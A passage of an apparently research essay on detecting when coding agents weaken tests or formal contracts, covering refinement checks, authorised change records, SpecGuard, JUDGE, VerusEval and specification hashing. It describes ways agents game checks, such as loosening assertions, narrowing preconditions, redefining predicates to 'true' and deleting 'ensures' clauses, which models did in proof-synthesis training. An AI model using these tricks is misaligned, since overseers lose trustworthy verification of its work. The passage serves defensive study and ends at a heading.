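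Flaky tests raise a similar problem. Suppose a test requires price(2) to return within 50 milliseconds, and it fails one time in ten because the testing machine is busy. An agent that raises the limit to one second weakens the suite. If the firm's website needs an answer within 50 milliseconds, the agent has removed a real requirement, and the right response is to run the test on a quieter machine. If a programmer chose the limit only to stop the test from hanging, the edit changes no requirement.

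All of these edits are meant to allow behaviour that the old suite ruled out, so a more accurate checker would reject them more reliably. Dropping a promise is sometimes legitimate, and a rule that assumes otherwise will block a good deal of normal work.

### How often programmers delete tests

Pinto and colleagues built a tool that takes two successive versions of a program and runs each version's tests on both. Across 88 versions they found 17,427 test changes, of which 9,775 were additions, 5,111 were modifications and 2,541 were deletions. When an old test failed on the new program, developers deleted it more often (1,594 cases) than they repaired it (1,121 cases).

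Over 92% of those deleted tests failed because they no longer compiled, typically because they called something the new version didn't have. The researchers checked ten of these, and in each case the developers had removed the feature or provided it in another way. The remaining 112 tests still ran but failed. The researchers examined 30 of them at random and found that all were obsolete, even though these deletions look more suspicious, since a programmer in a hurry might delete a failing test instead of fixing the code.

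A rule that blocked the deletion of failing tests would therefore have blocked mostly correct maintenance in these projects. The samples are small, though, and the changes were made by human programmers before coding agents existed. The study also compares published releases, so it misses any test deleted and restored between them. Across 17 more closely spaced versions of one program, repairs made up 20% of all test changes, compared with 9% across that program's releases.

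Another 947 deleted tests would still have passed. Developers seem to have moved or renamed most of these tests, since three-quarters of the deletions left the suite's branch coverage unchanged. A checker should compare whole suites, because a test that disappears from one file may have reappeared in another.

Only 9.9% of the repairs changed assertions alone. Adding a method call, removing one and dropping an argument each occurred in nearly half of the repairs. Many ordinary repairs would therefore need the same kind of translation as price(2, "UK"). The researchers also saw developers delete assertions from tests that already passed. They didn't count these cases, so the study can't show how often people loosen tests without good reason.

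### A refinement can protect a bug

The simple rule also accepts edits that it shouldn't. As the price(0) = 1 example showed, an agent can strengthen the suite by adding a test that records a faulty result. The rule then makes the fault harder to remove. Before the agent's edit, the suite didn't specify a result for class 0, so a programmer could have corrected the code and added price(0) = 0 as a refinement. Afterwards, changing the assertion from 1 to 0 is an incomparable edit, and the rule rejects it.

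Agents are likely to do this when they treat the code as the authority on what the tests should expect. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* instructs agents to update outdated tests to "reflect current source behavior" and not to change the program. That is reasonable in a benchmark built from changes the developers had already accepted, but where the code might be wrong, an agent following the same instruction would copy any fault into the tests.

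Requiring approval for every new test would mean a lot of reviewing, since additions made up 56% of the changes that Pinto and colleagues recorded. It takes less work to run each new test on the program as it was before the agent's work. A reviewer who worries that the agent has turned an old bug into a requirement can start with the tests that pass. In the study, 1,664 of the 9,775 added tests already passed on the previous version. Most such tests will be harmless, and a test that failed on the old program may still record a new bug.

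### Refinement relative to an authorised change

The rule for dropped promises is fairly simple to fix. A checker can allow for the part of the requirement that has changed, instead of requiring the new suite to refine the old specification everywhere.

Let D be the set of inputs on which the requirement changes. For each input x, let S(x) be the outputs that the old specification permits, R(x) the outputs that the new requirement permits, and T(x) the outputs that the edited suite permits. The edit passes if two conditions hold:

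- for every x outside D, T(x) ⊆ S(x)
- for every x inside D, T(x) ⊆ R(x)

The suite must still enforce every old requirement that the change doesn't affect, and it must enforce the new requirement where the change applies. This is still ordinary refinement, because the checker builds an updated specification, which uses R inside D and S everywhere else, and tests whether the new suite refines it.

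If the firm lowers class 2's price to 2, then D = {2} and R(2) = {2}. The updated specification permits any price for class 0 and only price 2 for classes 1 and 2. The table shows the result of applying the rule to five possible suites.

| Suite after the edit | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| price(1) = 2, price(2) = 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | passes |
| price(2) = 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | fails at class 1 |
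| price(1) = 2, price(2) ≠ 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0, 1, 2 | fails at class 2 |
| price(1) = 2, price(2) = 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | fails at class 2 |
| price(0) = 0, price(1) = 2, price(2) = 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | passes |

The first suite contains only the authorised change. In the second, the agent has also dropped price(1) = 2, which the price change gives it no reason to do. The check fails because class 1 lies outside D. The third suite rules out the old price but doesn't require the new one. The fourth is the original suite, which now fails because it requires a price the firm has abandoned.

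The last suite passes because it adds a requirement for class 0. If 0 is the wrong price for class 0, neither the relative rule nor the simple rule catches the mistake.

The other hard cases fit the same pattern with a different R. For a removed feature, R permits anything on the affected inputs, or requires an error if the firm wants one. For a mistyped price, R contains the price from the list. For an accidental detail, R is looser than S. If the new requirement in the JFreeChart case was that the year before 1900 is 1899, the deletion of the old test passes only if another test checks for 1899.

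The repair has trouble with tests that relate several inputs. Suppose the original suite also contains price(1) < price(2), because heavier parcels should cost more. The new price for class 2 breaks this assertion, but D = {2} doesn't show whether the firm has given up the principle or overlooked it. If the checker keeps the assertion, no pricing function can satisfy the updated specification. The checker should report the contradiction and leave the decision to the firm.

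An authorisation should also apply only once. After the edit, the updated specification replaces the old one, and D is empty again. Otherwise, an agent could use last month's price change to justify another change to class 2 today.

### Conditional equivalence and change contracts

Researchers in regression verification have faced much the same problem when trying to prove that a new version of a program still behaves like the old one, which serves as the specification. Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo (2010), in *Conditional equivalence*, point out that checking full equivalence is of limited help with most bug fixes and new features, which change behaviour on purpose. They propose requiring the two versions to agree only on a subset of the inputs.

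*Regression Verification for Programmable Logic Controller Software* (Beckert, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2015) applies this idea to factory machines. In its example, a crane carries workpieces to a conveyor, and a new version of the software makes the crane take metal pieces to a stamping machine first. The old and new versions should behave identically as long as no metal piece arrives. Programs P and Q are conditionally equivalent under a condition φ if P(i) = Q(i) for every input sequence i that satisfies φ. Here φ is "no piece is metal", and D contains every sequence that violates φ.

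The example also shows how D can grow larger than intended. The crane software's behaviour depends on earlier inputs, so the condition covers the whole sequence of workpieces. Once one metal piece has arrived, the proof no longer guarantees anything about how the crane handles later non-metal pieces. For programs with memory, whoever defines D needs to specify when the old behaviour should resume.

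Beckert and colleagues define a broader relation for revisions that change the inputs or outputs themselves. Someone states which old inputs and outputs correspond to which new ones, and the proof compares the corresponding cases. The firm could use this to match price(2) with price(2, "UK").

It can be hard to list the affected inputs in advance. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, instead use a property to identify the old behaviour worth keeping. The new version must agree with the old one wherever the old one satisfied the property, and may differ elsewhere. Suppose the property is "the price matches the price list". If the faulty function charges 2 for class 2 when the list has 3, then class 2 falls into D automatically. The property must come from a trusted source.

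Conditional equivalence preserves the old behaviour outside D but requires nothing inside D. A new function that charges 0 for class 2 would still pass, so the rule for edited tests also needs R.

*Software Change Contracts* (Yi, Qi and colleagues, 2014) develops a closer precedent for Java, the "change contract". A change contract specifies when a program's behaviour should change and how. It can describe the new output in terms of the old one, which often makes it short. If the firm decides to add 50 grams of packaging to every billed weight above zero, the contract only needs to specify that the new result is the old result plus 50 whenever the old result was above zero. Where that condition doesn't hold, any difference between the two versions counts as a regression.

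Yi and colleagues also used change contracts to decide whether a failing test is out of date or the program is wrong. They took a test from the date library Joda-Time and wrote contracts for two methods that had changed. Their checker determined whether the test would pass if the methods changed exactly as described. It approved the developers' updated test and rejected two versions with outdated expected values. If the checker approves a test but the test fails when run, the program is wrong.

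A comparison of test files can't make this distinction. The change-contract check can, but it doesn't replace the comparison, because it establishes only that the test should pass. If an agent deleted every assertion, the test would still pass this check. The two checks should be used together, with the change contract supplying D and R and the refinement check making sure that the test still enforces them.

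The contracts were short, averaging 2.7 lines per changed method, and the checker took 7.4 seconds on average. But these figures come from only 18 changes, all to Joda-Time, and the experiment on outdated tests used a single test.

### Who may set D

The repaired rule depends on an accurate account of what changed. If an agent can choose D and R itself, the rule accepts every edit. The agent can set D to all the inputs on which the old and new suites differ, and R to whatever the new suite permits, so that both conditions hold automatically.

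The agent's explanation also adds no independent evidence about what the firm decided. The agent can write "updated the test to match the new price" whether or not the firm changed the price, and it may believe the explanation because it inferred a price change from the code.

Comparing the old and new programs doesn't solve this either. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe how to compute conditions under which two versions are equivalent. The result shows a reviewer where behaviour changed, but not where it was supposed to change. If a checker used the computed difference as D, it would accept any test edit that matched an accidental change to the code.

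D and R therefore have to come from someone entitled to set the requirement. A short instruction can supply both, such as a manager's "charge class 2 the same as class 1", although turning it into a checkable specification is a separate problem. A firm can also give standing permission for minor changes, such as rewording error messages, so that nobody has to approve each one.

An agent can still draft the change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a workflow for chip design in *Spec-Driven Hardware Evolution via Executable Contract Refinement and Proof-Guided RTL Update*. An automated system turns a feature request into a contract for the next version. It tests the contract on the new feature and on old behaviour that should survive. It also checks that the contract's assumptions don't exclude valid inputs, which would weaken the contract as narrowing a precondition does. A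 human designer then reviews the contract, and the system starts to change the design only after the designer approves. If the contract itself has to change, the system returns to the designer.

The order matters because an agent that has failed a test has an incentive to describe the requirement in a way that excuses the failure, and approval in advance removes that opportunity. The reviewer also has less to read, since a statement such as "class 2 now costs 2" is much shorter than the edits that follow from it. The workflow has had only one case study, on part of a machine-learning chip, so it's unclear how often work on real projects would have to stop for another review.

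The record of the approved change also needs to be kept where the agent can't edit it. Yi and colleagues propose storing the change contract in the project's version history beside the code change. That works when a trusted programmer writes both, but a coding agent that makes the commit could write a contract to fit its own edit. In that case, the checker should read the contract from a separate record that only authorised people can change.

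### Tests that should change but still pass

The simple rule always allows a test to be left unchanged, since every suite refines itself. This can be a mistake after an authorised change. Suppose the suite contains price(2) ≠ 0 instead of price(2) = 3, and the firm sets the new price at 2. The corrected program and one that still charges 3 both pass. The relative rule rejects the unchanged suite because it doesn't enforce the new requirement inside D.

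Agents often overlook such tests. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* measured this with 314 tasks from ten Java projects. Each task gives the agent a program its developers had just changed, along with the tests from before the change. The agent must find the tests that need attention, update them and add any that are missing. The benchmark compares the agent's choices with the developers'.

The seven combinations of agent software and model scored between 45.7% and 49.4% on F1, a measure that falls if the agent misses tests the developers changed or changes tests they left alone. The average was about 60% for tests that had started to fail and about 36% for tests that still passed but no longer properly checked the updated behaviour. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which are now several releases old, so current agents may do better.

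One task comes from jsoup, a library for reading web pages. The developers changed where jsoup inserts line breaks in its output. A test called `unwrap` removed all line breaks before comparing the output with the expected text, so it passed before and after the change. The developers rewrote it to compare the formatted output directly. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode, running on Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex, all repaired the task's three failing tests and left `unwrap` unchanged.

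Looking for tests that call the changed code is not a good substitute. A simple program that did this found 59% of the stale tests, compared with an average of 42% for the agents, but it also flagged more than 39,000 tests that the developers hadn't touched.

The agents also changed tests unnecessarily, averaging about 3.6 in tasks where the developers changed only one. Some of the extra edits may have been improvements, since the benchmark counts any departure from the developers' choices as an error. The relative rule is a more useful way to judge them. When an extra edit affects only inputs outside D, the old promises still apply, and the checker can reject the edit if it breaks one.

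## Comparing edited tests with the stated requirement

A firm can authorise a price change in one sentence, but a program can't compare that sentence with a test until someone turns it into a formal specification. A tool that reliably turned requirements into formal specifications could check an edited assertion against the requirement itself, instead of against old tests that may be wrong or out of date. SpecGuard, which Biyani and Dvijotham built to find tests that contradict a task's description, already does much of this.

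### How SpecGuard proves a conflict

SpecGuard treats the written description as the authority on what the program should do. The existing code provides context but may contain the bug, and the tests may be wrong. Three agents running on the same language model write files in Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs. A small program called the Lean kernel checks those proofs.

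1. The first agent reads the description and the code, with the tests hidden, and writes a function that computes the intended output for each input.
2. The second agent translates the test assertions into Lean. Its instructions forbid it to repair or judge them.
3. The third agent writes a connector, which works out the input each test uses, runs the first agent's function on it and compares the result with what the test demands. The connector must not use the expected answer to work out the input, and it returns "none" if the function can't represent the test's situation.

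SpecGuard then tries to prove in Lean that every test case has a connection and that at least one assertion fails. The function is executable and the tests check for specific values, so the kernel only has to calculate the results.

In one example from Django, a Python web framework, the description requires years to have four digits with leading zeros, but an altered test expects year 1 to appear as "001". The first agent wrote a function that pads any year to four digits. The connector ran it on 1 and got "0001", and Lean confirmed the mismatch. The functions can be much longer. For another Django task, about dates in web traffic, the first agent wrote 192 lines that read three date formats.

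### What the proof leaves to trust

The proof shows that any program that behaves like the generated function must fail at least one translated test. Anyone can confirm this by rerunning the kernel, without trusting the language model. But concluding that the real tests contradict the real description also requires trusting that the function matches the description, that the Lean assertions match the tests, and that the connector pairs them correctly.

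The function can also require too much, because it gives exactly one output for each input. The pricing requirement leaves the price for class 0 open, but the function has to return something for it. If it returns 0, a harmless test that expects price(0) = 1 looks like it contradicts the requirement, unless the agent has added a special value for "unspecified". An allowed set avoids this problem because it can contain all four prices.

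Biyani and Dvijotham report a manual audit of 60 certificates (their term for the proofs), 15 from each of four models. The annotator judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. The 52 included all 30 from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

In one case from the plotting library matplotlib, the altered test expected an error from a call that should succeed. The Lean function could not represent an error, so the connector reported a failure. The verdict was correct, but the same proof would have succeeded regardless of what the test required.

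The audit covered only certificates for tasks that contained a conflict, so it doesn't show how often SpecGuard claims to prove a conflict in a task that has none.

### How often SpecGuard finds the conflict

The main experiment used 349 SWE-bench tasks, each with a test altered to contradict the description, as in *ImpossibleBench*. To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the same tasks with their original tests. They also compared SpecGuard with a GPT-5.6 Sol judge, which examined each task five times, and used the majority verdict. All figures in the table are percentages.

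| Method | Detected | Certified | Missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2 | none | 39.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

The two headline results, 72.8% detected and 51.1% certified, come from different models. "Detected" includes cases where running the function exposed a conflict but SpecGuard couldn't complete the proof.

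With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected no more conflicts than the judge, but it passed far fewer of them as sound. It returned "inconclusive" for about a third of the tasks, while the judge always gave a definite answer. Whether this helps depends on what happens to the inconclusive cases. If a person reviews them all, SpecGuard and the reviewer together can catch about 92% of the conflicts, but they also hold up about 24% of the sound tasks.

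SpecGuard can't do much when the description doesn't specify the behaviour that the altered assertion tests. This was the case in 51 of the 349 tasks, and "inconclusive" is usually the right answer for them. GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless certified a conflict in 32% of its runs on these tasks, presumably by taking the expected behaviour from the code or from general knowledge. Those verdicts were correct here, but code is a risky source when checking whether an agent has copied a fault from it.

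Of 99 wrong verdicts that the researchers examined, 69% arose in the connector (which matches the two translations), 20% in the specification and 8% in the translated tests. None came from Lean's proof checking.

The researchers also collected 22 genuine conflicts from recent GitHub projects. SpecGuard, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found nine and certified eight of them. It returned "no conflict" for one and "inconclusive" for the other twelve. Since every case contained a conflict, this trial can't measure false alarms.

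### From bad tests to an agent's edits

Biyani and Dvijotham built SpecGuard to find bad tests before a coding agent starts work. They didn't test it for judging the agent's own edits. To try this, a firm could translate the requirement before the agent starts, store the translation where the agent can't change it, and later compare it with the original and edited versions of each changed assertion.

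The table shows what this would reveal about four edits to the assertion price(2) = 3.

| Class 2 should cost | New assertion | Old assertion | New assertion's result | Verdict on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | price(2) = 2 | agrees | conflicts | hides a fault |
| 2 | price(2) = 2 | conflicts | agrees | correct update |
| 3 | price(2) ≠ 0 | agrees | agrees | unjustified weakening |
| 2 | price(2) ≠ 0 | conflicts | agrees | needed a change, but too loose |

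Only the requirement separates the first two edits, so it supplies the outside evidence that a refinement rule lacks.

A conflict check alone would miss the last two edits. The weakened assertion, price(2) ≠ 0, doesn't contradict the requirement because a price of 3 satisfies it. Deleting the assertion wouldn't contradict the requirement either. Under SpecGuard's instructions for comparing two versions of a test, an assertion missing from one version counts as satisfied in that version.

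To catch these edits, the checker must also determine whether the new suite still enforces the requirement. The translated function can supply the set R(x) from the relative refinement rule, at least where the requirement fixes a single output. If the function returns 3 for class 2, then R(2) = {3}, so price(2) ≠ 0 is too loose and the edit fails the check.

SpecGuard was more accurate when it had both versions of a test. In a separate experiment, the second agent received the original and altered tests without being told which was which. Detection rose from 57.0% to 73.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 72.8% to 89.4% with Claude Fable 5. Having both versions makes it clear which assertion is in dispute, so the translations are easier to compare. An edited test always has an earlier version, so a check on an agent's edits can use both.

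These results may still overstate how well SpecGuard would judge an agent's edits. Every altered test in the experiment contradicted the description, whereas an agent may loosen an assertion or change a fixture. With GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks that depended on fixture data already had the highest rate of wrong verdicts, 27.4% when the model was given only the altered tests.

The method also needs a description detailed enough to translate. If someone only asks the agent to make the test suite pass, the request contains no price to compare with the assertion.

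### Translating the specification back into English

One way to check a formal specification against its requirement is to translate it back into plain English. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model writes this translation without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares it with the requirement.

For example, suppose a requirement asks for a method that removes the first element of a list, but the formal contract says to remove the last. A verifier accepts code that satisfies this contract, but the English explanation mentions the last element, so the second model detects the difference.

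Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications. The specifications were written in three proof languages (Lean, Isabelle and Rocq) and in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that proves code meets its contract. All 182 mismatched Dafny pairs passed verification, so a successful proof is little evidence that the contract is the right one.

Each method's score was the average of how often it accepted a faithful specification and how often it rejected an unfaithful one. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the language. When it was also given a list of harmless rewrites and common errors, it scored between 83.0% and 88.9%. claimcheck scored between 87.9% and 93.1%.

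Hiding the requirement from the first model contributed to this. When that model could see it, the method rejected 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful specifications, probably because the explanations drifted towards the requirement. SpecGuard hides the tests from its first agent for a similar reason.

claimcheck's advantage is less clear for a firm that mainly wants to catch bad translations. Most of its gain came from accepting more faithful specifications. On Lean, the language SpecGuard uses, it rejected 88.4% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 95.9% for the single model with the list. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did about as well with the list alone as it did with the extra translation step.

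The benchmark also contains only single contracts and theorem statements. A 192-line function has many more places where an error could go unnoticed, so these scores may not hold for SpecGuard's longer specifications.

### Does translation only move the trust?

The firm used to trust its tests and now has to trust, in part, a language model's translation. Lean can prove that two formulas conflict, but it can't prove that a formula means the same as an English sentence.

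Independent translations are usually assumed to contain different mistakes. Two models can translate the same requirement separately, and a solver can search for an input where the results differ. A disagreement means at least one translation is wrong or the requirement is ambiguous. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a tool compares five translations this way and returns specific cases, such as a temperature of exactly 40°C, that show where the wording needs to be clearer.

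Disagreement between translations seems to be a reliable warning of errors. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) had pairs of agents translate the requirements for four hardware designs. Only 44 of the 98 translations matched the intended meaning, yet all 45 disagreements between the pairs involved real errors. Accepting each translation as written certified 23% of the violated requirements as satisfied. Requiring the translations to agree, along with several other checks, reduced this to zero.

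The drawback of the stricter rule was the amount of human review it required. On the reference designs, it accepted only 31 of 104 translated requirements without sending them to a person.

Models can also often disagree about fairly simple text. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one agent turned the numerical conditions for joining a clinical trial into a Dafny specification. Another read the same text and wrote code that had to meet that specification. When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, the code met the specification for only 59.3% of the documents. The rate fell from 78.6% for documents with one to three conditions to 15.4% for those with eight or more. For other pairings of models, the rate was between 14.3% and 53.0%.

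Some of this disagreement came from the set-up, because Maji told the first agent to read literally and the second to infer the clinical intent. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show which agent was wrong. It also tested only four pairings of models.

A pass is weaker evidence when the two agents don't work independently. In an earlier version, both agents received the same list of extracted facts, and 50 of 52 documents passed on the first attempt, but any error in the list would have reached both agents. In the later version, one agent passed by calling the other's specification from its own code, and Dafny accepted this.

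Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because models often share mistakes. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, measured how often two wrong translations were wrong in the same way. On one set of programming problems, 25.2% of such pairs had the same meaning. This fell to 21.9% when the model wrote the two translations in languages built to force them into different structures. On a second, harder set, the same change reduced the rate from 10.1% to 5.7%.

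Collecting more translations and choosing the most common one doesn't remove a mistake that many of them share. For one of Dai and colleagues' problems, 8 of 30 translations contained the same error and only 5 were correct, so a vote picked a translation with the error.

Programs written by coding agents can also fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 agent-written versions of one program on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the affected versions had made the same geometrical mistake, and a few failed because of an ambiguity in the specification. Combining versions still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote among three.

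In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from a mixture of models, and 24% when they all came from one model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference.

For edited tests, the most dangerous shared mistake is one that the coding agent and the agent translating the requirement both make. Suppose the firm writes that class 2 "moves to the class 1 rate" and means the rate before a discount, but both agents read it as the rate after the discount. The coding agent changes the test to the wrong price, and Lean finds no conflict because the translated requirement contains the same wrong price.

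Shashank's code experiments suggest that such coincidences are common when a request is unclear. Three Claude models each wrote programs for ten requests that contained contradictory rules. In nine of the ten, all three resolved the contradiction the same way. The models' own tests accepted all 33 resulting violations of the requests. Comparing two separate translations, together with the other checks, left only three undetected. All three came from one request, which both translators and all three programmers had misread in the same way. A further translation of the ambiguous phrase exposed those three too.

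SpecGuard runs all three of its agents on the same model. For judging edits, it would be safer to translate the requirement with at least two models from different developers, none of them the model behind the coding agent. When the translations differ, the tool can show the firm a short question such as "Should class 2 cost 2 or 3?" The firm then doesn't have to trust the agent that edited the tests, though the models could still all misread the requirement in the same way.

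## Tools that compare contracts and expose weak ones

If a project already has formal contracts, nobody needs to translate a requirement before checking the code. Dafny has a verifier built into the language, and other tools do the same for existing languages, including Verus for Rust, OpenJML for Java, and Frama-C and ESBMC for C. They turn the code and its contract into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver shows that no permitted input can lead to a forbidden result, the code meets its contract on every permitted input, including those no test covers. A run-time checker is simpler, evaluating the precondition and postcondition while the program runs, so it checks only the calls that happen.

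All of these tools use whatever contract is in the file when they run. Suppose an agent leaves the faulty pricing function unchanged but weakens its postcondition from price(2) = 3 to price(2) ≠ 0. The function still returns 2 for class 2, but the verifier now accepts it, and the verifier's output looks the same as after a real repair.

Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus give some indirect protection. They check each function separately and rely only on contracts for information about the functions it calls. If the billing code's contract depends on class 2 costing 3, its proof fails when the pricing contract stops guaranteeing that price. But the agent can loosen the billing contract too, and if no verified caller relies on a guarantee, the agent can remove it without causing an error.

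### Asking a solver which contract is stronger

Charalambous and colleagues built JUDGE, a tool that compares two contracts for the same C function without analyzing the function's code. JUDGE uses a solver to check whether the second contract permits every input-output pair that the first permits, and vice versa. The two results together give one of the usual four verdicts of a refinement check.

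Each "no" comes with a counterexample, a specific pair that one contract permits and the other forbids. For the change from price(2) = 3 to price(2) ≠ 0, it could be class 2 at price 1, which shows a reviewer what the firm would lose even if they don't understand the formulas. If the contracts are incomparable, JUDGE gives a counterexample in each direction. For a change to price(2) = 2, these would be class 2 at price 2, which only the new contract permits, and class 2 at price 3, which only the old one permits.

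Charalambous and colleagues used JUDGE to test whether it is worth making a contract stricter than its callers need. Three language models wrote contracts for programs from a set of 51 C programs averaging about 20 lines. Each model then tried to strengthen its contracts over up to five rounds, and JUDGE compared the first version with the last. It found the two equivalent in 18 of 20 cases for Claude Opus 4.8, 13 of 15 for Kimi K2.6 and 14 of 18 for Qwen3.6-27B. In the other eight cases, the last version was stricter.

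These results describe the contracts and give little evidence of how reliable JUDGE is. The models' edits were meant to make each contract stricter, so the experiment barely tested whether JUDGE can catch a weakening. None of the contracts came from an agent trying to get its own code accepted.

### What the two questions leave out

JUDGE couldn't put the contracts in order in about 40% of the round-by-round comparisons, because a postcondition contained a phrase like "for every element" or followed a pointer to another part of memory. It works only on functions whose inputs and outputs have simple types such as numbers, so it can handle the pricing function but not a function that sorts a list of parcels.

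The two questions also don't cover the list of what the function may modify. JUDGE compares those lists separately, and only as text. In C, `o->w` and `(*o).w` refer to the same location, so a text comparison can report a change when only the notation differs.

Ignoring the list can also make a contract look less strict than it is. Suppose the pricing contract doesn't let the function modify anything, and its postcondition repeats that the customer's balance stays the same. If an agent deletes the repeated clause, the contract is still just as strict. But when the list is ignored, the new contract seems to permit a changed balance, so the questions point to a weakening, and a reviewer spends a few minutes on a false alarm.

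Charalambous and colleagues state that JUDGE never makes a contract look stricter than it is, as long as the two contracts share a precondition and a modifies list, but an agent's edit may well change the precondition. For example, suppose a contract has no postcondition and guarantees only that the function modifies nothing when called with class 0, 1 or 2. If the agent narrows the precondition to classes 0 and 1, the function may now alter the customer's account whenever it prices a class 2 parcel. This weakening goes undetected because neither contract restricts the price, so the answer to both questions is yes, and the modifies lists are identical.

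JUDGE also leaves out termination, so it can't detect an edit that only removes the guarantee that a call will return. A checker for agents' edits should therefore compare the preconditions directly before it checks input-output pairs.

### Four proofs in Verus

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does compare preconditions separately. It uses Verus to compare each contract that a language model wrote for a Rust function with a reference contract. If the reference is the contract from before an edit, the four implications that *VerusEval* tries to prove mean the following.

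| Implication | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Old precondition implies new precondition | The new contract covers every call the old one covered |
| New postcondition implies old postcondition | The new contract permits no new results |
| New precondition implies old precondition | The new contract covers no extra calls |
| Old postcondition implies new postcondition | The new contract forbids no extra results |

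The first two implications are Liskov and Wing's rules for preconditions and postconditions. If both hold, the new contract is at least as strong as the old one. If Verus proves all four, the contracts are equivalent. Verus checks the implications in its own language, so the method can handle lists, "for every" clauses and helper definitions.

In one example, a function must return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated contract requires the result to have the right length but doesn't require it to come from the collection. Given a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract would accept [9]. Verus verified the program because it meets that contract, so only a comparison with the reference exposes the missing condition.

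Wang and colleagues use the plain version of the postcondition rule, which compares postconditions on all inputs, including those the precondition excludes. They chose it because a failure then points to a single clause, but it occasionally raises a false alarm. One occurred in a case about finding the smallest number in an array. The reference contract omitted the condition that the result must be in the array, which all 11 accepted contracts, from five models, included. When the researchers added the condition to the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to it. The last one failed only because the comparison didn't assume the array was non-empty. The guarded version of the rule should avoid such failures.

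The bigger limitation is that Verus may reject an implication either because it is false or because the solver couldn't find a proof that exists. Across 762 tasks, the models produced 13,716 files, and Verus accepted 7,081 that contained the required function. Wang and colleagues ran three checks on these 7,081 files: the contract comparison, a set of concrete input-output cases, and a check for trivial contracts. Only 42.3% passed all three, and at least one check flagged 53.5%. For more than half of the flagged files, the only evidence was a failed proof.

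A failed proof about an agent's edit should therefore count as "unknown" until someone finds a counterexample. Looking for one with concrete cases takes little effort. Wang and colleagues tested this by altering contracts and keeping only the alterations that the unchanged program still satisfied. Their stored cases detected 391 of 394 narrowed preconditions and 334 of 415 loosened postconditions, about 90% overall. Both kinds of change weaken a contract. When a loosened postcondition went undetected, it was usually because the stored cases included no wrong output that only the lost condition ruled out.

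The cases caught none of the 72 tightened postconditions, which doesn't matter to someone looking only for weakening. A firm could collect such cases from the old contract before an agent starts work and run them against the edited one in a few minutes. But the alterations were small edits to single clauses, so the detection rate could be quite different for agents' edits.

A difference between two contracts also doesn't show which one is wrong. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of the 762 reference contracts as suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36 of them. Of those 36, 20 left part of the program's behaviour unrestricted. The reference contracts were supposed to be the correct answers, and the contracts in an ordinary project are unlikely to be better.

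### Refusing any change to the contract

An agent that only repairs code or proves it correct doesn't need to edit the contract. A checker can therefore require the contract to stay the same, without comparing the old and new versions logically.

Di, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, found that they needed such a check when they trained language models to write Verus proofs. The models, especially the smaller ones, often cheated, most commonly by changing the specification. In Verus, `requires` introduces the preconditions and `ensures` introduces the postconditions. In one example, a model had to prove that a set of numbers was finite and had a certain size. It deleted the word `ensures`, so these two postconditions joined the list of preconditions above them. The caller now had to guarantee both, and the model had nothing left to prove.

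Their checker parses the program before and after the model edits it and computes a hash of each function's specification. It rejects the new version if a function has disappeared or a hash has changed. The hashes are computed from the parsed program instead of the raw text, so a change in spacing shouldn't cause a rejection.

If a contract and every definition it uses are unchanged, its allowed set is unchanged too. Checking for such changes needs no solver, can't time out, and works on contracts far too complicated for JUDGE.

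Contracts often refer to conditions defined elsewhere, so the fingerprint has to cover those definitions as well. Di and colleagues give an example from IronKV, a verified storage system, in which removing an item from a list must leave the list `valid`. A separate definition requires a valid list to be in order and have no duplicates. If an agent changed that definition to "true", the contract for removal would read the same but would no longer require the list to stay in order.

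Exact matching also rejects many harmless edits, such as renaming a variable or changing price(2) = 3 to the equivalent price(2) > 2, because they change the fingerprint. It also rejects real improvements, such as adding price(0) = 0, and any change the firm has asked for. For work that includes maintaining contracts, it makes more sense to accept unchanged contracts immediately and send the others to a solver or a reviewer.

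### Assumptions that replace a proof

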